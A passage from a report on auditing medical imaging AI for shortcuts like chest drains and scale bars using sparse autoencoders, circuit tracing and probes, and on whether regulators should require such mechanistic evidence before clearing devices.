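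When a patient has an untreated collapsed lung, the drain feature is already at zero, so silencing it doesn't change the score and the model still misses the collapse. Silencing it would reduce false alarms among patients who have a drain for some other reason, but the developers would have to retrain the model to make it rely more on the lung itself.

### Features that match medical knowledge

Much of the medical work with sparse autoencoders stops at labelling the features. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), an early example, uses features from chest X-rays to write radiology reports, which a specialist radiologist then assessed. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports, and uses a second AI model to name the features. It finds these features easier to interpret than MedCLIP's neurons and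 more likely to respond to a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) examines medical foundation models trained without labels and finds features that correspond to parts of the anatomy.

*Mammo-FM* (2025) traces a breast-imaging model's predictions of cancer risk to its 16,384 features, ranking them by their contribution. The researchers call the ranking causal, but a contribution score is closer to attribution patching than to an experiment on new patients.

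These four studies aimed to show that the features make medical sense. An audit has to look for features that don't, because a model with a clear feature for the edge of a collapsed lung may also have one for chest drains.

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) reports a possible shortcut in Mammo-CLIP, another breast-imaging model, studied on about 20,000 mammograms. On one task, detecting suspicious calcifications (tiny deposits that can be a sign of cancer), the model relied mostly on a small set of features. In several cases, keeping about ten of the 16,384 features and setting the rest to zero left the AUC close to its original value, while zeroing more than ten of the top features made it fall sharply. Of the ten features most active when calcifications were present, seven responded strongly inside the area that doctors had marked, and three did not.

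Another of the ten features responded to a patch of background. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model relies partly on confounding features. However, the feature was about as active in images without calcifications as in images with them, so by itself it could have done little to help the model tell the two apart. Nakka silenced features only in groups and did not test whether removing this one improved results on new data, so it remains only a possible shortcut.

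### Audits that went looking for shortcuts

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed audit tool, SemanticLens, which searches a model's neurons by text. It works on ordinary neurons, though it could also use the features of an autoencoder. For each neuron, the software collects the image details that activate it most and passes them to a second model that can match images with words. It then averages the second model's outputs to place the neuron on a map of meanings. An auditor can type "watermark" and get the neurons closest to that word, along with the diagnoses or classes they affect.

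The auditor also lists valid signs and known shortcuts, and the software compares every neuron with both lists. Some neurons match neither, and the auditor inspects those by hand. Identifying these unmatched neurons is the main advance over concept tests, which don't show when a concept is missing from the list.

In a classifier of everyday photographs, Dreyer and colleagues examined the neurons that mattered for the class "ox". They expected horns and fur, but among the unlabeled neurons they also found ones for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which often appeared in the training pictures of oxen. To test these cues, they generated pictures that contained a person, a cart or a palm tree but no ox. When a picture had only one cue, the classifier's "ox" score still separated it well from pictures of real oxen, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, and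 "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. Examining the neurons had revealed a shortcut that the researchers had not listed in advance, and the generated pictures confirmed it.

The melanoma audit was less open-ended. Dreyer and colleagues trained a network on a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. They took their list of valid signs from the rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution) and their list of shortcuts from earlier publications, which had reported hair, plasters, reddish skin, rulers and pen marks. They found neurons for several of these shortcuts, none of which anyone had planted. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and scale bars slightly towards "melanoma".

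They then tried two repairs. In one, they deleted the 40 of 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer that they had linked to shortcuts. In the other, they removed affected images from the training data, pasted artefacts at random onto the remaining images, and retrained the network. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on test images without artefacts, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when the researchers added artefacts to the test images, only retraining made the network much less sensitive to them. The network with the deleted neurons was still highly sensitive. A reddish tint, for example, reduced its accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%.

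The likely reason is that other neurons also carried information about redness, including some that served useful functions. A company could honestly tell a regulator that it had found and removed the "red skin" neurons, even though its product would still fail on red skin.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, wanted to predict from microscope images whether prostate cancer would return within five years, using a foundation model for pathology. They looked for features in the model linked to the way a laboratory prepares and scans tissue. For 8,141 samples, they had matching images from two scanning set-ups. They split the model's activity into 3,840 features and trained a simple classifier on these to tell the two set-ups apart. They treated the features with the largest weights as probably linked to the set-up and set them to zero. They then trained a relapse predictor on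 the remaining features, using images from only one set-up.

The table gives the AUCs for the two set-ups the suspects came from and for four kinds of tissue preparation or scanning not used in training.

| Predictor | Two familiar set-ups | Four unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no autoencoder | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 suspect features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
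| 3,500 suspect features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

Removing 256 features left the predictor slightly worse than the original model on unfamiliar images. Removing 3,500, or 91% of the total, improved on the original by less than one percentage point, and even that version did worse on very thin tissue slices (0.586 against 0.605). Removing so many features also makes the predictor simpler, which might help for reasons unrelated to scanners. The confounder was real and known in advance, but the benefit on new data was small.

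Fel and colleagues had the best result on new patients, in their experiment with planted drains. They gave a language model two instructions for sorting the autoencoder's features. One was to find features for tubes, drains and similar lines. The other was to find features for any cue that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, such as medical equipment. Under the second instruction, the model picked 38 features, including several for drains but also ones for heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the picture. Penalizing these features during training worked about as well as penalizing the tube features alone.

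This suggests that an auditor could find a drain shortcut without naming drains, though the mention of equipment was a strong hint. The language model was also given only the 120 features that best separated the two diagnoses in the training images. Because drains and collapses coincided perfectly in those images, a drain feature was almost certain to be among them. The language model was never given a drain label, but the researchers used such labels to balance the images it scored and to choose the best settings. A company facing an unknown shortcut would have no labels for either purpose.

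### Tracing circuits through vision transformers

A feature shows what a model represents at one point, and a circuit is meant to show how the model gets from there to its output. Most work on circuits in vision models has listed the neurons involved but not the connections between them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) traces the connections in vision transformers, a type of network now common in imaging.

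Their method starts with pairs of images. For each photograph of a zebra, say, software cuts out the animal and fills the gap with plausible background. The researchers then apply activation patching to one connection at a time, replacing what it carries with its value from the version without the zebra. If the "zebra" score barely changes, they discard the connection. The connections that remain are the circuit. They call a circuit faithful to a task if

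M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

where M(E) is the performance of the whole model, M(E_C) is its performance when only the circuit carries information about the zebra, and ε is a small tolerance.

Żukowska and colleagues report faithful circuits up to ten times smaller than those from earlier methods. They also used circuits to address a known weakness in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP can misidentify an object if someone writes a different object's name on it. The researchers found the circuit that carries the writing's influence and weakened its activity, which made the model more resistant to this error. This repaired a shortcut, but it required paired images with and without the writing, so the researchers had to know about the problem first.

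In a medical audit, the choice of image pairs could hide a shortcut. Suppose an auditor looking for the pneumothorax circuit edits the collapsed lung out of each X-ray but leaves the chest drain in place. Connections that carry only information about the drain would have the same activity in both versions, so swapping their activity would change nothing and the method would discard them. The resulting circuit would pass the faithfulness test but omit those connections. To find them, the auditor would have to edit out the drain. This is an inference from how the method works, as Żukowska and colleagues did not study X-rays.

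### Do two auditors find the same thing?

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several ways autoencoders go wrong. Some features never activate, and some are near-duplicates. A general feature can split into narrower ones, or lose part of its range to a more specific feature, so a "drain" feature might not activate for drains that enter from the left. Features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point. Cirillo and colleagues add that an autoencoder may not contain the concept an investigator is looking for. The absence of a drain feature is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores drains.

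The autoencoder's reconstruction also omits some of the model's activity. When Nakka replaced Mammo-CLIP's activity with the reconstruction, the AUC fell by less than 2%, and *Mammo-FM* reports almost no loss. These results are reassuring on average, but a shortcut that affects few patients could lie in the omitted part. A similar AUC also doesn't show that the model makes mistakes on the same patients after the replacement.

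Circuits vary even more. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result, and ask how much it would change with a different sample. They studied three small language models on simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again with each one. They also varied the wording of the examples and the search settings.

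To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 would score 60/140, or 0.43. They found that circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of variation. Part of the instability existed before the search began, because a connection's effect differed greatly from one example to the next even when they calculated it exactly. Faster approximate methods added further error, and the rule for deciding which connections to keep could turn small differences in the scores into large differences in the circuit.

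Méloux and colleagues tested only language models, so the size of the problem in medical imaging is unknown. But the causes they identify are not specific to language. A drain's effect on the pneumothorax score presumably also varies from patient to patient.

Work from 2025 shows that several incompatible explanations can satisfy the usual criteria equally well for the same model. This can happen, for example, when two components both detect drains and the next stage uses whichever is more active. A circuit containing either component alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so two auditors could submit different circuits that both pass every test of faithfulness. Worse, silencing either component alone would leave the model's output unchanged, so a careless auditor could conclude that the model doesn't use drains.

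Cirillo and colleagues give a real example of such redundancy. They gave a recording of rain to a vision transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. When they inserted activity from a recording of a vacuum cleaner into any one of the first three blocks, the answer changed to "vacuum cleaner". An auditor who tested only one of these blocks could have named it as the cause.

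Information can also remain in a form that the usual tests miss. Fel and colleagues trained a model to classify birds in images where the background always matched the species, then used a standard technique to erase information about the background from one layer. Afterwards, a linear classifier could barely detect the background at that layer, but a more flexible classifier still detected it almost perfectly. Two layers later, the linear classifier could too. So if a company erased "drain" from one layer and a linear test no longer found it there, the model might still be using it.

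### What Certified Circuits guarantee

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a partial remedy for unstable circuits. Its method runs any existing search procedure many times on random subsets of the example images. A component that appears in nearly all the resulting circuits is certified "in", and one that appears in almost none is certified "out". The method makes no decision about the rest and leaves them out of the circuit.

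The certificate covers changes to the set of example images. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, a component certified "in" or "out" would get the same decision for any set that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or replacements, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here p is the chance of leaving each image out of a subset, τ is the share of runs that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. If each subset leaves out 90% of the images and 95% of the runs must agree, r is 5. An auditor could then swap any five X-rays for any five others without changing the certified parts of the circuit.

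The theorem doesn't guarantee that the circuit describes the model correctly. It also doesn't cover a second auditor who uses a different search procedure, or a different hospital, whose X-rays would differ from the original set in far more than five places. In experiments on ordinary photographs, Anani and colleagues found that certified circuits were smaller than uncertified ones and up to 56% more accurate on unusual images. The theorem doesn't guarantee these results, and the accuracy gain applies only to the circuit running alone. The full model, which a hospital would use, is unchanged.

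The method could hide the shortcuts a regulator is looking for. In one example, the certified circuit for "African crocodile" keeps neurons that respond to teeth and leaves out an unstable one that responds to birds. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the aim is to find how the model recognises crocodiles. But the full model still contains the bird neuron, and an auditor would want to know about it. A shortcut that matters in only some images is likely to get inconsistent votes and so be left out of the certified circuit. The auditor should also ask for the list of undecided components.

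### When a simpler probe is enough

An autoencoder may be unnecessary if someone already suspects that a classifier relies on drains and has X-rays labelled for them. Fel and colleagues also computed a drain direction by subtracting the model's average activity on X-rays without a drain from its average activity on X-rays with one. A penalty on this single direction closed most of the gap between the drain-dependent classifier and one trained on balanced data. Several versions based on autoencoder features did somewhat better, but each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient's result changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

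*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* uses small classifiers to show where in MedCLIP's image network chest drains begin to matter. Up to block 13 of 16, the classifiers' confidence was low and similar for patients with and without drains, and it differed between the groups only after that. This gives an auditor a sensible place to start an experiment, with a tiny fraction of the effort of tracing a circuit.

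The best direction for detecting a shortcut is apparently not always the best one for removing it. In the bird experiment, penalizing the direction found by subtracting averages brought accuracy in the worst group to about 90%, compared with only about 80% for the direction that a trained classifier used to detect the background.

An autoencoder has an advantage when nobody has labels or suspects a shortcut, because it produces features that an auditor can look through. The ox audit shows that ordinary neurons can sometimes serve the same purpose.

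### Which documented shortcuts could these methods have caught?

All of these experiments used research models, so any conclusion about products on the market is an inference. That inference is probably easiest for scale bars. Dreyer and colleagues found a scale-bar neuron in a network trained on public skin photographs, and a commercial network trained on similar pictures may well have formed one too. Finding it would have given the maker a reason to test scale bars before Winkler and colleagues did. But the maker would still have had to paste bars into the pictures to learn that some styles were harmless while another made the program classify every mole as melanoma.

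It is less certain that an audit would have revealed the problem with surgical ink. If the network had learned to associate ink with melanoma, an audit could have found an ink feature. If the network was unfamiliar with ink, an autoencoder trained on the company's own images would have had few examples of ink to learn from and probably would not have learned a feature for it.

Chest drains are common in hospital X-rays and easy to recognise, so most pneumothorax models would probably have a drain feature. The planted experiment makes it plausible that an auditor would notice this feature. It is harder to predict how clear the result would be in a real model, where drains and collapsed lungs only partly coincide and the model also uses the appearance of the lung. A company that noticed the feature would still need to compare the model's results for patients with and without drains to learn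 how many collapsed lungs the model was missing.

The COVID-19 models relied on text markers and the edges of the picture, among other things. The language model in the drain experiment flagged both kinds of feature as suspicious, so an audit might well have found them. Switching off those features would probably have achieved little, because DeGrave and his co-authors concluded that the COVID-19 models had many redundant clues.

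A shortcut is harder to spot when the model relies on recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital. An autoencoder might divide a signal this widespread among many features, none of which would look suspicious. An auditor with hospital labels could find these features the way Witte and colleagues found scanner features. But a company with images from several hospitals could also just test the model at a hospital it wasn't trained on.

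The methods seem least likely to catch a model that uses a patient's sex or age as a shortcut. The images that most activate a feature for sex or age might share nothing that a radiologist or a language model would think to name. External validation can miss this kind of shortcut too, so evidence about a model's internals would be most valuable here. None of the medical experiments has yet found such a shortcut.

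## Should clearance depend on mechanistic evidence?

The best argument for requiring mechanistic evidence is that a test score won't reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut if the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images. The best argument against is that doctors already use treatments nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Much of that debate is about explanations for a doctor treating one patient. A reviewer deciding on clearance has different needs, which makes some of the arguments stronger and others weaker.

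### Shortcuts that all the test images share

Reviewers who clear a product are predicting how it will perform in the hospitals that buy it, and they may be wrong if every test set contains the same misleading clue. Supporters of requiring mechanistic evidence argue that reviewers need it because examining a model's internal features can show whether the model relies on that clue.

Kästner and Crook argue that companies can't close the gap with more tests because there are too many possible inputs. A 224 by 224 pixel picture with 256 shades of grey has about 10^120,000 possible versions. But a modest random sample of X-rays from the hospitals that will use a product would measure its accuracy there quite well, just as a poll can measure opinion without asking everyone. The problem is that companies test on X-rays from other hospitals, often taken after treatment has begun.

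The misleading clues, or confounders, are also hard to remove. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Grote (2023) considers two remedies that don't require explaining the model: training on larger and more varied data, and stripping the confounders out of the images. Either could work in principle, but he doubts that either is enough alone, because privacy rules keep medical datasets small and there are too many possible confounders to remove.

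It is less certain that internal evidence would fill the gap. Kästner and Crook's main example is the picture-and-text model CLIP, which identified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. They say ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain. Kästner and Crook point out how dangerous a similar weakness would be in an airport weapons scanner. However, anyone who thought of sticking a label on an apple could have found the fault without looking inside. Internal evidence is useful here mainly because it can suggest which test to run.

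Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic analysis is most needed for tasks such as verifying that a model lacks some capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But they warn that an analysis may find one route to an output and miss others, so a company's failure to find a drain feature is weak evidence that the model lacks one. The argument from shared shortcuts is a stronger reason to require companies to search for those shortcuts than to require them to explain the whole model.

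### Predicting performance at new hospitals

Hospitals buy new scanners and treat new kinds of patients after a product has been cleared. A reviewer who knew that a pneumothorax model relied on chest drains could predict that it would do worse in an emergency department, where most patients have not yet been treated. The reviewer could not predict this from hospital ward test scores alone. *The evidence that evidence based medicine omits* argues similarly that doctors often need evidence of mechanism to apply a treatment result to patients outside the study.

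Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor performance at a new hospital reflects the quality of the algorithm and its training data, which a company can disclose without explaining any output. A clinician can compare her patient's age and ethnicity with those of the patients in the training set. They add that a model can be wrong even when its explanation looks sensible.

Their reply works for recorded factors such as age, but fails for chest drains, which few datasets record. However, none of the medical experiments described earlier showed that reviewers with a mechanistic account could predict performance at a new hospital better than reviewers with good subgroup results. For example, removing scanner-related features from the prostate-cancer model barely improved its results on unfamiliar slides.

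### Does the drug comparison hold?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses both examples to argue that medicine should put accuracy ahead of explanation. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote London's warning that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something to offset the lost accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen quote other defenders of this view, who add the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery as examples.

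Good evidence of benefit can justify a treatment without an account of how it works. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares this to judging a hammer only by whether the person using it did a good job. Doctors also have reason to distrust plausible mechanisms. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the nearby lymph nodes and the chest muscles, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after less drastic surgery.

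The comparison with drugs is weaker when results have to transfer from one place to another. Grote argues that the results of drug trials transfer much better than the measured performance of a model. A drug acts on the body, whose chemistry is mostly the same from city to city, while a model acts on an image, which also depends on the scanner, its settings and what doctors have already done to the patient. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

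A vision model can lose far more of its effectiveness between settings than most drugs would. For example, a model that detects only drains would have a sensitivity of 80% in a trial at hospitals where 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain by the time of the X-ray. Its sensitivity would fall to 10% in an emergency department where only 10% of these patients have one.

Drug trials are not a perfect standard either. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. Doctors also know more about "unexplained" drugs than the comparison implies. US drug labels must summarise what is known about a drug's mechanism or state that it is unknown. Nobody fully understands lithium's effect on mood, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they take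 special care with patients whose kidneys work poorly. Knowing that a model relies on drains would help in the same way, by identifying patients for whom the product is unsafe, even though most of the model would remain unexplained.

Imaging products also rarely get trials as strong as those for drugs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, oppose requiring explanations and instead want more clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. They acknowledge that most AI devices reached the US market through the 510(k) route, usually without a clinical trial. Lunde found tests on outcomes that matter directly to patients for only three of 1,357 devices. London's argument may justify clearing an opaque product after a good trial, but few products have had one.

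A diagnostic program arguably needs less evidence than a drug, because investigators can compare its answers with a reference standard without randomly assigning patients to treatments. That comparison measures accuracy, but Hatherley and colleagues point out that better accuracy doesn't guarantee better health, since doctors may ignore or misread the output. Even a prospective trial could fail to reveal the drain shortcut if it enrolled patients already on the wards. Enrolling patients on arrival, before treatment, would probably reveal it without any explanation of the model.

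*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, and it discusses the lithium example as an objection to this view. Its reply, which Blackman and Veerapen quote, is that doctors who prescribe lithium at least know their own reasons for choosing it. They might decide against it for a patient whose age or ethnicity was poorly represented in the trials. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, doctors don't know which factors affected the recommendation. This difference matters to the doctor but has little bearing on clearance, because a reviewer isn't choosing a treatment for anyone.

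Another reply, from Cinà and colleagues, is that medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because operators have to control the ways the machines can fail. Grote observes, though, that most clinicians couldn't explain how ultrasound or a CT scanner works. Hospitals can rely on these machines partly because engineers understand them, whereas perhaps nobody understands what a neural network has learned.

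Researchers can find out more about how a network works than about how a drug works. Lithium acts in a living brain, which they can observe only in part, while Barez and colleagues note that a network's internal states are easy to observe and change. A company that has never looked for shortcuts inside its own model therefore has less of an excuse than a drugmaker that can't explain its drug, since more effort may not reveal the drug's mechanism.

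### Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes uses in the first place, and that the supposed loss of accuracy is usually a myth. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions by more than that difference.

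She also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. A limited set of data can't single out one best model, so many models may have nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models simple enough to understand. Test scores are poor evidence of how a model works for the same reason, since a large set of equally accurate models may also contain some that rely on drains.

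Rudin's examples from power grids, credit and criminal justice mostly concern tables of facts such as age or previous arrests. Babic and colleagues agree that simple models can do well on such data, but say that images are different and that requiring interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability has no clear definition in computer vision. Her evidence in this field is the prototype network, which is about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from.

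Grote resolves much of this dispute by separating very simple models from designs that combine a deep network with interpretable parts. He doubts that the simple models are feasible for medical images but views the combined designs more favorably, such as one that compares mammograms with earlier cases as radiologists do. The results for MedicalPatchNet and for concept bottleneck models on knee X-rays also suggest that such designs need not lose much accuracy. Babic and colleagues are therefore wrong that interpretability requires giving up deep learning. However, these designs still contain an opaque network, so Rudin's solution is only partial for images.

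Any loss of accuracy still matters. If an interpretable program found 87% of collapsed lungs and an opaque one found 90%, the interpretable program would miss 30 more in every 1,000. But the comparison is fair only if the test images contain no shortcuts, such as the chest drains used to treat collapsed lungs. If they do, some of the opaque program's advantage may come from detecting drains and would disappear in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

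Hatherley and colleagues add that a less accurate program could help patients more if doctors were more willing to use it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency of experts to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. People do this more often when a program seems opaque. A good reader study could answer this question for a particular product, because it measures what clinicians do with the output.

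Mechanistic methods largely avoid the dispute because investigators can apply them to a finished network without restricting its design. Requiring mechanistic evidence for clearance would bring the dispute back. Babic and colleagues warn that if regulators accepted only algorithms that could be explained well, developers would have to avoid more complex ones. Companies might choose a smaller network because its features were easier to document, even if a larger one found more disease.

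### Systems that work without a clinician

The case for a requirement seems stronger when no clinician checks the output. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray may catch a small collapse that the model misses, but if the model works alone, the patient may go home. Blackman and Veerapen reject most arguments for requiring explanations, but they find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling. They complain that supporters of explanation often treat every opaque program as if it made decisions alone.

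One reply is that more autonomy calls for stronger evidence, but not necessarily mechanistic evidence. IDx-DR, for example, reached the market after a trial in the kind of clinics that would use it. Clinicians are also a weaker safeguard than the argument assumes. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a biased model made them much less accurate, with or without heat maps. A system that assists clinicians but relies on a shortcut could therefore do much of the harm an autonomous one would.

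Babic and colleagues make an exception for systems that ration care. If a program allocates a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people should be able to judge whether the rules are fair. The same principle might apply to triage software that reorders a radiologist's queue, since moving one patient's scan up delays someone else's.

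### Do the objections to heat maps apply to mechanistic evidence?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) advise against requiring explainability in AI used in clinics. They argue that current explanation methods can mislead people about individual patients, and that rigorous validation, at the developers' own sites and elsewhere, is a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. Their position deserves particular attention because Oakden-Rayner also led the study that exposed the chest-drain problem using relabelled test images.

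Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for what users gain from a bad explanation. They have in mind explanations from a second, simpler program that imitates the original program's outputs. Such an explanation may have nothing to do with the real reasons for a prediction, yet users feel that they understand the prediction. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation.

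*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help users understand a system and make clinicians more accurate. But the heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the biased model, so we can't assume these benefits.

The charge of imitation applies less to mechanistic evidence. If an investigator turns off a drain feature and the pneumothorax score falls, the effect occurred in the model itself. Cinà and colleagues explain that when a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody can tell whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place, because the map doesn't show the model's high-level representations. Mechanistic methods try to reveal those representations.

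Other parts of the criticism still apply. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that only approximates the first, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features it extracts may be illusory or have no effect on the output. Circuits can also change with the choice of example images, as the experiments on language models showed. A neat circuit diagram could give a reviewer as much false confidence as a heat map gives a doctor, and would take more expertise to challenge.

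Babic and colleagues accept one use for approximate explanations, helping researchers think of hypotheses to test, and contrast it with making explanations a condition of sale. But a reviewer could use mechanistic evidence in the same way, by asking for tests on edited images or on patients without drains when a feature looks suspicious. The decision would then depend on the test results, so a misleading feature would waste some time but not determine the outcome.

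Babic and colleagues also argue that doctors can trust a drug without understanding it because they know that the FDA and other experts have examined the evidence. This is a good reason not to burden every doctor with explanations, but the doctors' trust depends on how well reviewers do their work, so it doesn't justify asking less of reviewers.

### Choosing and checking the evidence

A company that wants its product cleared has a reason to submit the explanations that look best. Rudin describes a milder form of this selectiveness in research papers, which often show a heat map only for the correct answer, so readers don't learn that the map for a wrong answer may look the same.

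Because mechanistic results vary, companies can more easily select favourable ones. Suppose a model relies on drains and an honest analysis has a 90% chance of finding the feature. If a company ran 20 independent analyses with different settings, the chance that at least one would miss it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The company could submit only that one and describe its procedure truthfully. Companies can also choose favourable test images, but regulators limit this by expecting them to fix their targets before the test. Regulators could ask companies to do the same with mechanistic evidence.

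Reviewers would also have to recognise a poor analysis. They have long experience with sensitivity and confidence intervals, but activation patching is newer, and choosing the wrong comparison images can hide the shortcut they are looking for. This objection is valid for now, although researchers affiliated with the FDA have already proposed criteria for judging explanations, including whether they match the model's mechanisms. An agency can hire or train specialists, as it does in statistics, but if the rule took effect before it had them, it would receive files that nobody could properly check.

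### Weighing delay against missed shortcuts

Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic research takes much more time and labour than other ways of explaining AI. Rudin proposes banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, but she concedes that the ban could drive companies away from useful work if regulators applied it too broadly. Delaying a good product also harms the patients it would have helped.

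A simple calculation shows what the balance depends on. Suppose a sound product would help doctors find 50 extra collapsed lungs a year, and the mechanistic work delays it by six months. The delay costs 25 diagnoses. Suppose a product with a hidden shortcut would cause doctors to miss 30 collapses a year for five years before anyone noticed, or 150 in all. Let f be the share of products with such a shortcut, and c the share of those that mechanistic review would catch and other tests would not. Ignoring the faulty products that slip through, the requirement prevents more missed diagnoses than it causes if

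150 × f × c > 25 × (1 − f)

If the review catches every hidden shortcut, the requirement is worthwhile when more than about 14% of products have one. That threshold rises to 25% if the review catches half of them, and to about 63% if it catches one in ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many products on the market have hidden shortcuts or how many of those a review would catch. But the formula shows why a conditional rule is easier to defend than a mandatory one. A conditional rule would apply mainly to products with a gap in their tests, which are more likely to have hidden shortcuts, and would spare the others the delay.

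Cinà and colleagues suggest that explanations could sometimes save time. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, so a company that found its model relying on something medically implausible could abandon or repair the model before starting a trial. This gives companies a reason to look for explanations even if regulators don't require them.

Some supporters hope a requirement would also improve the methods. Rudin says researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable modelling, and companies can profit from keeping their models secret. Her second, milder proposal is to make companies that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would force them to try those methods. Requiring mechanistic evidence could similarly create paying customers for better tools.

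Requiring mechanistic evidence could create demand for bad methods as easily as good ones. Rudin criticises European rules on explaining automated decisions because they don't make clear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Companies could satisfy a similarly vague requirement for mechanistic evidence by submitting an impressive report without testing anything. Regulators could instead encourage better methods by funding research or accepting mechanistic evidence as optional support, neither of which would keep a product off the market.

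### Who wants a requirement?

Philosophers and ethicists have taken the clearest sides. Blackman and Veerapen describe two camps. One follows London in putting accuracy first, and the other follows Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Kästner and Crook come closest to asking for mechanistic explanations as a condition of use.

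In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic methods as a complement to behavioural tests. They say many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". The survey mainly concerns transformers and the safety of advanced AI, not medical devices. DeGrave and colleagues called explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use after their COVID-19 study, but after their later audit of skin-cancer classifiers they recommended closer scrutiny of test data.

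Regulators have mostly kept to performance tests, including the FDA in its 2025 draft guidance and 2026 discussion paper. Participants in the British regulator's 2025 workshop thought insight into algorithms was valuable but doubted that existing methods provide it. Europe's aviation regulator has gone further than any of the medical regulators.

Radiology researchers have tended to value explanations without requiring them. Pearson (2020), in *Interpretability of radiological AI deemed essential for clinical adoption*, reports a commentary by Despina Kontos and Aimilia Gastounioti of the University of Pennsylvania. Despite the headline, they suggested that interpretability might not be essential, though it could speed adoption. They said explanations help people fix the causes of wrong answers and can allay suspicion that right answers result from confounding.

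Industry groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and MedTech Europe have complained mainly about the cost of regulation in general, not mechanistic evidence specifically. Both would probably oppose making such evidence mandatory.

Patients may care less about explanations than the people who speak for them do. Hatherley and colleagues, who favour interpretable systems, cite a study of citizens' juries, in which members of the public weighed interpretability against accuracy. Participants were less likely to prioritise interpretability in healthcare than in other settings.

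## How could a requirement be written and enforced?

A regulator could require a mechanistic explanation of every model, or only of those used in risky cases. It could instead require companies to show, by any method that works, that their models don't rely on particular shortcuts, or it could reward companies that volunteer evidence. All four options depend on audits that are usually right, but researchers have measured the accuracy of audits only on models whose faults they planted or already knew about. A regulator would also need access to the models and a way to keep the evidence current when companies update them.

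### Four possible rules

The table sketches how each rule might work. The details are illustrative, since no regulator has adopted any of these rules for vision systems.

| Rule | What the company submits | Who checks it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal duty | An account of the features that drive the output, with the experiments behind it | Specialist reviewers at the agency | The account does not reproduce the model's behaviour within a preset margin |
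| Duty triggered by risk | An account of how one suspect feature affects the output | The agency or an outside auditor | The feature changes the output by more than a preset amount |
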